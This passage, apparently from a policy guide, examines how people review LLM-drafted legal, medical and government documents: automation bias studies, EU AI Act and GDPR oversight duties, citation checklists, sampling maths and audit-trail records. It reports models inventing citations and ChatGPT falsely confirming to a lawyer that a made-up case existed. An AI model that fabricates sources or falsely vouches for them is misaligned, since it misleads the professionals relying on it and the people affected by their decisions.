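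Reviewers can also reject good advice. A reviewer who rejects every second output will catch many errors but also discard much of what the model got right. In a trial of 50 American physicians by Goh and colleagues, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this. According to Medical Economics, people often override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most.

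### Lawyers and officials

Experiments on how well lawyers, officials or compliance staff catch errors are hard to find, and there may be none in which researchers planted false citations and counted how many were caught. The nearest evidence from science is that fabricated citations have passed several peer reviewers at a leading AI conference.

*Who Checks the Citations?* offers some indirect evidence from briefs that lawyers filed in American federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before LLMs were in common use. An AI checker found more than ten citation typos that the lawyers had missed. Although these were typos rather than invented citations, they show that a brief can reach an appeals court without anyone having checked every citation against its source.

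The medical results probably don't transfer directly to fabricated citations. A doctor who examines an ambiguous scan carefully may still misjudge it, whereas a lawyer who looks up a fabricated case in a good database will almost always find that it doesn't exist. We don't know how many lawyers look up every case. Checking whether a real case has been misrepresented is more like reading the scan, because the lawyer has to read the judgment and decide whether it supports the claim.

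For public officials, the closest study involved caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a randomised trial found that a chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. That benefits applicants, but an average gain can hide cases that caseworkers got wrong with the chatbot and would have got right without it.

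### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

As models improve, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but the total number they miss can still fall. In 1,000 pictures, Wolfe's volunteers would have missed about 35 tools when tools appeared more often and three when they appeared less often.

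In the medical experiments, errors appeared in about 22% of the drafts in Biro's simulation and 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study, far more than most reviewers encounter. Real reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors because errors are rarer, or a larger share because a missed one could harm a real patient or client. The experiments are therefore evidence that reviewers miss errors, but their catch rates don't predict how well a particular office would do.

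Hallucinated citations are rare in some legal drafting. On the 92 drafting requests in *Who Checks the Citations?*, the best 2024 version of GPT-4o hallucinated 1.23% of its case citations, and the later GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57%. A lawyer checking the GPT-4o drafts would look up about 80 real cases for every false one. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

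Time pressure makes careful checking less likely. Lawyers have told American courts that they did not have time to check AI-generated citations, and van Zyl reports that automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly. Organisations often buy AI tools to save time, so managers may give each reviewer more work. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the monthly number of lung scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Patient deaths and the time from order to diagnosis did not change noticeably, so a heavier workload does not always cause harm. But those radiologists had a tool built for one narrow task and decades of professional practice in reading scans.

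People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a flagged spot in seconds, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is an interpretation of separate studies, and nobody has tested it directly.

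The polished style of LLM output is another plausible cause, because a fluent, confident letter looks like the work of a careful colleague. But Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior lawyer reviewing a trusted junior's draft may therefore make the same kind of mistake.

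Finally, reviewers may lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. Van Zyl treats this as showing that AI reduces doctors' skill. Sánchez is rightly more cautious, because the study covered only three months before the change and three months after it, and the patients may have differed. Nobody has established whether drafting with LLMs has a similar effect on lawyers or officials.

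### Does review make a tool safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that these policies assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, which people have not shown they can do. If they can't, the requirement offers false reassurance and can make a faulty tool acceptable. An agency that could not defend letting software decide who receives a benefit can say that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always follows the software.

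Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that evidence before the agency could use the tool. He does not propose removing people from the process.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the operator takes the blame for a failure they could only partly control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

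One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on the operators.

Doctors who use AI may face a similar problem. Sánchez points out that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, and for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has begun to receive claims in which AI may have been a factor, and the doctors' regulator has received complaints about doctors misusing AI.

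The Northwell study, in which radiologists found hundreds of clots that the software had missed, gives defenders of human review a good reply to Green. Imperfect review can still prevent a lot of harm. If a model makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 letters and reviewers catch 30% of them, they prevent six serious errors. A human decision-maker can also listen to an objection and change the decision, which matters to the person affected even if the error rate stays the same.

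These replies justify keeping reviewers, but they do not answer Green's main point. Reviewers who catch 30% of the serious errors still miss 14, and they miss 28 if the tool lets the office send 2,000 letters in the same time. Reviewers catch most errors in some settings and few in others, so having a review step does not show that an organisation's own reviewers are effective. Green is right that the organisation should have to find out whether they are.

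The MASAI trial in Sweden shows that such testing is feasible. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Cancers that emerged between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The trial tested radiologists and software together, which is more informative than testing the software alone and assuming that a radiologist will catch its errors.

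Elish's argument fits a doctor who has 15 seconds for each report and no say in buying the tool, but it fits the lawyers in Mata much less well, because they chose to use ChatGPT and had time to look up the cases. A fair test is whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to catch the error. If the reviewer lacked any of these, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job.

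### Which remedies help?

Training is the most common remedy, but physicians in the Pakistani trial showed automation bias even after a 20-hour course. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial could not test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI system do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A model can write a persuasive reason for a false answer as easily as for a true one. A link to the exact passage in a source is more promising because the reviewer can check it without trusting the model, but it helps only if the reviewer opens it.

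The evidence is better for warnings about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings from three LLMs from different families.

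The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. The trial cannot show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light raised the scores. If all three models make the same mistake, the light could turn green and make the physician less careful.

Legal citation checkers could provide similar warnings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 with access to legal databases found 84.4% of the errors that researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, working through the Claude Code agent, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 found only about half of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. If lawyers ran such software after checking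 the citations themselves, it could only add to the errors they had found.

Making people think before they see or accept the advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or click to request it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked them less. The participants were not professionals doing their own jobs. A reviewer annoyed by a delay may also do something else until it ends. Asking reviewers to write down their own view first seems more useful for a diagnosis or a benefits decision than for a citation, because a reviewer's own opinion about whether a case exists has little value.

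Organisations could also plant errors. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of weapons into baggage X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors how many they miss. A law firm could add two false citations to some drafts each month and count how many its reviewers find. Reviewers would see errors more often, and the firm would learn its own catch rate, but it would have to remove every planted citation before sending the draft out. The biomedical experiments show that planted errors work for measuring performance, but they did not test whether regular use makes reviewers better at finding real errors.

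Override rates are easier to collect, and Sánchez proposes studying them as a possible safety indicator. They would be a poor target on their own, because a reviewer told to reject at least 10% of outputs could comply by rejecting correct ones. If an independent expert also rechecks a random sample of accepted outputs, the supervisor can find errors that the reviewer let through.

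## What must a human review cover?

Laws on human review mostly concern whether a person must be involved and what powers that person needs. They seldom list what the person must check. An organisation could meet every legal requirement on oversight and still send a patient a letter that cites an invented guideline, so it needs its own checklist.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only high-risk AI systems. Article 14 applies to providers. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act site, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

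- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. A bank that bought a credit-scoring tool with an override button would breach Article 26 if the staff overseeing the tool had no authority to use the button.

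Neither article requires anyone to open a source or compare a draft with the file. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, the Act does require two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context is convincing because a provider cannot control how many letters a hospital gives each reviewer, even if it puts a warning in the manual.

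### Why most drafting is not high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose can appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, public benefits and justice.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads that list. They are not binding, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

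Under the draft, a provider cannot take a tool out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to check the output. A tool on the list is exempt only if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. A tool that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or finances, is never exempt. The table shows how the European Commission would treat some typical tools.

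| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the case file | High-risk |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare court documents | Not on the list |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits | High-risk |
| Gives an official general references to the relevant law | Probably exempt |
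| Summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Assesses only companies' creditworthiness | Not on the list |

Most of the LLM drafting described so far would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The brief in Mata would fall outside them because a party's lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. A consultant's report to a government would too, as would, in most cases, a tool that only writes discharge letters. The Victorian child protection report is harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, social services can count as acting on a court's behalf when the court appoints them to prepare a report, so a tool sold for writing such reports could be high-risk.

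The exemption for summaries assumes that the official will also read the medical reports, but an official with a long queue may read only the summary.

General chatbots are harder to classify. Under the draft, a chatbot marketed for almost any purpose can count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its terms, manuals and advertising. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this effectively a presumption that such chatbots are high-risk and warns that providers may find it hard to overcome, since many advertise their tools for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

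A benefits office might use the chatbot to assess claims even though the provider has excluded those uses. The European Commission warns that a deployer who changes a system's purpose this way may take on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, the original provider need not hand over its technical documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The office would then have to show that a model it did not build and cannot inspect meets the Act's requirements.

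### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay came partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

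Some later accounts still give the old date. For example, *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (The Brussels Times, 28 August 2026) gives employers 2 August as the start date for the rules on hiring tools.

The 2024 Act already set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities use, in a paragraph about systems on the market before the rules begin. The law firm Cooley gives the right dates for most systems but lists this deadline as new. The better reading is that a benefits office buying a newly launched system in 2028 does not have until 2030 to comply. Older systems in private use come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the start date.

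A weaker duty already applies to every deployer, whether or not its tools are high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required deployers to take measures on AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to understand and use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendments softened this duty, so an employer must support its staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets more specific competence and training requirements for high-risk systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

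### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, whatever tool is used. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented.

An official who decides a claim and then asks an LLM to write the letter has not made an automated decision. If the model recommends a refusal and the official signs it without checking, the decision may in effect be automated. European data protection authorities say human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

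The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in 2023. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a written recommendation that officials almost always follow, although SCHUFA concerned a number rather than text.

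Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it.

These tests concern what the reviewer did. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary can't have considered all the relevant data, however senior they are. An organisation can expect questions about how long its reviewers took, which documents they opened and how often they changed the result.

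### Three American rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, so the duty to review depends on the profession.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check a tool's output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion also calls for the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion is advisory, and each state's conduct rules bind its lawyers.

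Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises securities brokers, requires a qualified senior employee to approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. For messages to fewer people, the firm can use risk to decide which ones to review. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

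Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. They can leave both out if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. The statute does not define how careful that review must be, so a clinic could drop the disclaimer after a 15-second glance. The patient would then have less information, with little added protection from the review.

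### Before anyone writes a prompt

The employee needs to check whether the data is allowed in the tool before entering it, because correcting the output later does not undo a disclosure.

An organisation can settle most cases in advance with a short list that matches each approved tool to the kinds of data staff may enter. A hospital might allow staff to enter patient records in its contracted drafting tool, but no patient information in a public chatbot. If a tool or type of data is not on the list, staff should not use it until someone with the authority to decide has approved it.

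An employee with permission to use the tool should still enter only the data the task needs. A clerk who wants help with a letter about one patient, for example, has no reason to paste in 620 records.

Nobody else is normally watching when an employee types a prompt, so this check depends on one person who may be in a hurry. Limits on bulk downloads are a useful backup.

### Before the text goes out

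The table lists the checks for a finished draft. The first five apply to every citation and the last three to the whole text.

| Question | What the reviewer does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Looks it up in an official or trusted database | No court has a record of the case |
| Is it the source named? | Matches the title, authors or parties, date and number to one record | A real title with invented authors |
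| Does it support the claim? | Opens it and reads the passage in context | The article argues the opposite |
| Is it in force? | Checks for repeal, amendment, overruling, withdrawal and start date | The guideline was withdrawn last year |
| Does it apply here? | Compares the place, date, people and facts it covers with this case | An adult dose in a letter about a child |
| Are the other facts right? | Compares names, dates, amounts and events with the file | The letter gives the wrong date of admission |
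| Is anything important missing? | Lists what the text must contain before reading the draft | The letter omits an allergy |
| Does it disclose anything it should not? | Reads it as the recipient would, including attachments, comments and tracked changes | Another patient's record number |

The reviewer should not check a citation by asking the model that produced it whether it is real. One of the lawyers in Mata did that and received false confirmation from ChatGPT that an invented case existed.

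A citation can pass the first three checks and still rely on a case that has been overruled. From 1984, American courts followed Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council, which required them to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. A model trained on 40 years of opinions that rely on Chevron may well still cite it. The case exists, the name is right and it supports the old rule. Lawyers find overruled cases with a citator, a service that lists how later courts have treated a decision.

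Start dates cause similar errors. A consultant who told a client in September 2026 that it was already bound by Article 26 of the AI Act would have cited a real provision and described it accurately, but the provision would not have applied for more than another year.

Deciding whether a source applies often takes the most judgment, and the reviewer has to know the case as well as the source. A housing officer in Cardiff may receive a draft that correctly quotes a current English statute, but Wales has its own law on most tenancies. A medical guideline may be sound for most adults but exclude patients with kidney disease.

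Checking citations alone would not have caught the error in the Victorian child protection report, because the passage about the doll cited nothing. A reviewer would have had to compare the passage with the case file and think about what it meant. To catch omissions, a reviewer can open the file before reading a draft letter and list a few points the letter must contain, such as current medicines or the deadline for an appeal.

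### Who should review, and when to refuse

A trained assistant can confirm that a source exists and matches its description, but only someone who could have written the document unaided can decide whether the source supports the claim, is still in force and applies to the case. A large office can divide the work this way, as long as the expert knows which checks the assistant has done and does not assume the others were done.

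Outputs with serious consequences need a reviewer who did not write the prompt. The person who asked for the draft knows what it was meant to say and may want it finished, so they may overlook errors. Independence also depends on pay and targets. A reviewer judged only on the number of letters approved has a reason not to look closely. Lawyers who practise alone have no colleague to ask, but they can still open every source, preferably some time after drafting.

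The reviewer must be able to refuse an output without asking permission. If a manager wants to release it anyway, the manager should give written reasons and take responsibility for the decision by name. If anyone senior can quietly reverse a refusal, it gives little protection, and the reviewer will probably stop refusing after a few reversals.

The organisation should settle the rule for stopping an output in advance, before a deadline makes every exception look reasonable. A workable version has four parts:

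1. If any citation fails a check, the document stays in the office. A source that the reviewer cannot find counts as a failure.
2. The writer finds real support for the claim or removes it, then reconsiders any conclusion that depended on it. Deleting only the citation, as the lawyers in Couvrette did, is not enough.
3. After one fabrication, someone rechecks every other citation in the document, because the model may have invented more than one.
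4. If a second document from the same tool or template has a fabrication, the office stops sending that kind of document until it finds the cause.

Delay can also do harm, so the rule needs a way to deal with urgent work. A lawyer with a filing due tonight can leave out the unverified passage or ask for more time. A doctor whose patient is going home can write the essential instructions without the tool.

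### Sorting outputs by consequence

Few organisations can fully review everything their staff write with an LLM. It makes more sense to choose which outputs get a full review by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could correct it in time. The legal categories are a poor guide, because a tool outside the high-risk list can still produce a dangerous letter.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
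|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | A summary of a staff meeting: check a sample | A newsletter to 40,000 customers: one person checks it fully before release |
| **Serious harm** | A benefit refusal that a fresh decision can replace, with back pay: check every citation and key fact before release | Advice to stop a blood thinner, or a court report on a child: full expert review and an independent second check |

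An output can threaten several interests at once. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on four levels. The method has no numeric scores and does not average across rights. This is also sensible for letters and reports, because an average would hide the seriousness of a report that could wrongly keep someone in prison but poses no risk to their privacy or property.

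A right of appeal makes an error easier to undo in principle, but many people never use it. If only 3% of people appeal, most wrong refusals are likely to stand. Back pay also arrives too late for a tenant who has already been evicted. The organisation should check how often people challenge refusal letters and how long a correction takes.

The category can change with the recipient. A summary may need only a light check if an official reads it alongside the full file, but it needs a full check if the official forwards it to someone who will never see the file.

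### Reviewing 500 letters a day

Suppose a public agency uses a language model to draft 500 letters a day, each with four citations, and the model fabricates 1% of the citations. Of the 2,000 citations each day, 20 would be fabricated. If reviewers catch 60% of those, eight a day would still reach the public, or 2,000 over 250 working days. These figures are illustrative, and an agency can replace them with its own.

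At three minutes a citation, the work takes 100 hours a day. A reviewer who can do six hours of careful checking a day can check 120 citations, or 30 letters, so the agency needs about 17 reviewers. Three minutes is enough to open a familiar guideline and read one passage, but far too little for an unfamiliar judgment. At 15 minutes each, the same citations would take 500 hours a day.

If the agency has only five reviewers and still sends every letter, they have 54 seconds for each citation. The agency could truthfully say that a person reviews every letter, but few reviewers would have time to open a source.

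McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the human in the loop needs real work to do, and that oversight costs a little at first and saves a great deal later. For this agency, the initial cost is substantial. It may still be worth paying, but the agency should include those 17 salaries when it calculates the drafting tool's savings.

Software that checks citations before the reviewers see them could help. Suppose it stops half of the fabrications, leaving ten. If the software and the reviewers miss fabrications independently, the reviewers catch 60% of those ten, and four go out.

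The software's misses and the reviewers' misses may not be independent. The software may catch mostly obvious fabrications, which the reviewers would have caught anyway, and miss convincing chimeric references that also fool people. Reviewers may also relax because they know the software has already checked the letter. Either effect would lower the share of the remaining fabrications that reviewers catch.

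| Arrangement | Fabrications that reach reviewers | Share reviewers catch | Fabrications sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Software first, independent misses | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Software first, some shared misses | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| Software first, heavily shared misses | 10 | 20% | 8 |

In the last row, the software stops ten fabrications a day, but the public is no safer than before. The agency can find out which row applies by planting known errors and recording whether the software, the reviewers or both catch them. The software also saves hardly any time if reviewers still check every citation it passes, because 1,990 of the 2,000 remain.

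Using fewer citations would help more. If each letter needed only one, there would be 500 to check, which would take 25 hours, and five reviewers could check them. At the same error rates, five citations would be fabricated and two of those would go out.

The agency could also keep a library of approved sources, with someone responsible for removing outdated ones. The model would choose an entry and ordinary software would insert the reference word for word, so the model could not invent or alter it. Someone would check each source once instead of in every letter. Reviewers would still have to decide for each letter whether the source supports the claim and applies to the person.

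### When is a sample enough?

An organisation can check a sample of its letters to estimate how often they are wrong, but this doesn't protect someone who receives a wrong letter that nobody checked. Sampling is therefore enough on its own only when errors are minor and easy to undo. When errors could be serious, sampling can serve as a second check, with an expert rechecking some of the letters that reviewers have already approved.

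Small samples are unreliable when errors are rare. If the agency checked 50 of its 2,000 citations at random, it would find none of the 20 fabrications about 60% of the time. With 300, the chance of finding none falls to about 4%, and the work takes 15 hours instead of the 100 needed to check all 2,000. These figures assume that the checkers catch every fabrication in the sample. If they catch only 60%, they will find none in a sample of 300 about 15% of the time, so the sample needs the agency's best checkers and more time per citation.

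As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. An error-free sample of 300 items suggests a rate below 1%. For the agency, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 20 fabrications a day.

The agency also needs a rule for what to do when a sample contains a fabrication. It might hold and check all of that day's letters after finding just one. At a 1% fabrication rate, a sample of 300 would trigger that rule on about 96% of days, so the agency might as well check every letter from the start. With only one fabrication a day, the sample would catch it about 15% of the time. That detection rate may be acceptable for reminders about office hours, but not for letters that stop someone's income.

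The agency should sample letters at random, but it can take more from new templates, unusual cases and the weeks after a provider updates its model, as long as it also takes some from every other group. A sample of only suspicious-looking letters can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest.

Professional rules already allow some sampling. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, for example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set, checked by hand, showed that the summaries were accurate. That is reasonable if the new contracts resemble the ones in the test and the tool has not changed since. A test on English leases shows little about how well the tool will summarise French loan agreements.

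In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR limits when an agency can review only a sample of decisions. If a model decides 500 claims and an official reviews 50, the other 450 claimants receive solely automated decisions. The agency needs one of the article's exceptions for those decisions, along with safeguards such as a way for each person to obtain human review. If an official has properly decided every claim and the model only writes the letters, the agency can review only a sample of the letters without making the decisions automated.

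## What should the record of an output contain?

When a false letter gets past the reviewers, the organisation has to work out how it happened, often months later, when nobody remembers the case. An investigator will ask what someone requested, what came back, which system produced the draft and what documents it had read. They will also ask who checked the draft, what that person changed and who approved its release. In the Victorian child protection case, the department's logs recorded only who had visited the ChatGPT website, so an investigator could answer almost none of these questions from them.

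### One letter, one complete entry

Suppose a city pays heating grants under its own rules. Paragraph 7 of those rules has only two parts. Paragraph 7(1) gives people 28 days from their first winter bill to apply, and paragraph 7(2) lets the benefits office accept a late application for a good reason, such as illness.

The table gives the full audit record for an invented case. A woman who has been in hospital applies after 40 days, and the office refuses her application in a letter that cites paragraph 7(3). The letter came from a drafting tool that uses RAG on the scheme rules.

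| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, when and why? | Time, user, purpose | 3 November 2026, 10:01 UTC; caseworker 118; decision letter for application 412 |
| What was the request? | Prompt | Write a letter refusing this application. It arrived 40 days after the first bill. She says she was in hospital. |
| | System instructions | Version 12: write plainly and cite the paragraph that supports the decision |
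| Which system produced the draft? | Model version and settings | The model's exact dated version; temperature 0.7; drafting tool release 3.4 |
| What had it read? | Retrieved passages | Scheme rules, edition of 1 April 2026, full text of paragraphs 7(1) and 7(2) |
| | Tool calls | One search of the rules, two passages returned; citation checker switched off under waiver 7 |
| What came back? | Output | Full draft, including "Under paragraph 7(3), we cannot accept late applications for any reason" |
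| Who checked it, and what did they change? | Reviewer's edits and reasons | Reviewer 204; draft open for 19 seconds; rules not opened; surname corrected because of a typing error |
| What went out? | Final document | Full text as sent, still citing paragraph 7(3) |
| Who approved release? | Approval | Reviewer 204, 10:04 UTC |

System instructions are directions that the tool adds to every prompt, usually without showing them to the caseworker. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the model's wording varies.

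Some of these fields need more detail than an office might think to keep. The tool should save the passages of the rules rather than a link, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The record should also give the model's exact version, because a provider may point the same general name at a newer one. The office should keep the draft and the final letter as separate texts, so that software can work out the edits and the reviewer only has to supply the reasons for them.

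To find out where the error came from, the investigator looks for the earliest field that contains paragraph 7(3).

| Where paragraph 7(3) first appears | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Whoever wrote the instructions |
| Prompt | The caseworker |
| Retrieved passages | The collection of rules, which may be out of date or corrupted |
| Output | The model |
| Final document | The reviewer, who added it while editing |

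Here paragraph 7(3) first appears in the output, so the model invented it and the reviewer missed it. If the retrieved passages had included a paragraph 7(3) from an old edition, the model would have quoted its source correctly, and replacing the model would not have fixed the error.

The prompt also shows that the caseworker had already made a mistake by asking for a refusal without considering whether a hospital stay was a good reason under paragraph 7(2). Deleting the false citation from the letter would not have corrected that mistake.

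### Records of the system behind the letter

The entry shows an investigator that the citation checker was off, but not who allowed that or why. To record those details, the office needs records about the system as well as the letter. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a design for such records.

Their trail covers a system from the choice of a model and its training data through testing and release to monitoring and incidents. In one of their examples, a fictional bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version was live that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, which customers could reach it and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. These facts are often scattered across configuration files, test logs and emails.

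The design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software called emitters report technical events, such as a new model version or a changed setting. People use the same layer to enter three kinds of decision:

- an approval, such as permission to release a model to more users
- a waiver, which relaxes a normal control for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, which is a signed statement that, for example, the office has a licence for its data.

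The record of each decision includes its owner, reason, scope and any conditions. The second layer stores everything in one append-only sequence, so the software can add entries but not edit or delete them. The third layer lets auditors search the sequence, check that it is intact and export part of it as evidence. The system can also log those exports to show who looked at what.

Keeping decisions beside technical data is the most useful part of the design. In the benefits office, the trail might contain these events:

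1. On 1 September the head of benefits approves the tool for grant letters, on condition that the citation checker runs on every letter.
2. On 12 October a developer installs version 12 of the system instructions, which tells the model to cite a supporting paragraph.
3. On 20 October the head of digital services signs waiver 7, which switches off the checker until 30 November because it is delaying letters.

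The investigator now knows that the reviewer was the only safeguard left on 3 November, and who made that choice. Version 12 may also have contributed, since it required the model to cite a rule for every decision and no rule banned late applications outright. The trail cannot confirm this because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, it records the order of events but not their causes.

Every event recorded in this design has the same core fields, including the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. If the record of a benefits letter carries the same deployment identifier, an investigator can trace the letter to the system's history. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any release. A benefits office could likewise require a recorded review before it sends any letter.

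Several companies often hold parts of the history, and a provider may refuse to share its logs. The design lets the provider publish a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless details, such as the model version. An auditor can then confirm that the entry exists and that nobody has altered it, without reading the rest.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python program. It plugs into a popular library for training models and a common framework for web services, and it has a command-line tool for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. The program shows that a developer can collect technical events and human decisions in one checkable log with little new code.

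The paper does not show that the log helps anyone investigate a real failure. The mortgage case and a second one about clinical notes are thought experiments. The team reports no trial in a working organisation, no test with auditors and no measurements of speed or storage, although it calls the overhead modest. It leaves those studies to future research.

As it stands, the program would also be little help with the heating letter. For each request, its web component stores the time taken and a hash of the request and of the response (a short code calculated from the text), and it can also store a brief preview. A reader could not recover paragraph 7(3) from a hash. The ready-made approvals are for datasets, models and releases, so a developer would have to add events for the review of individual letters.

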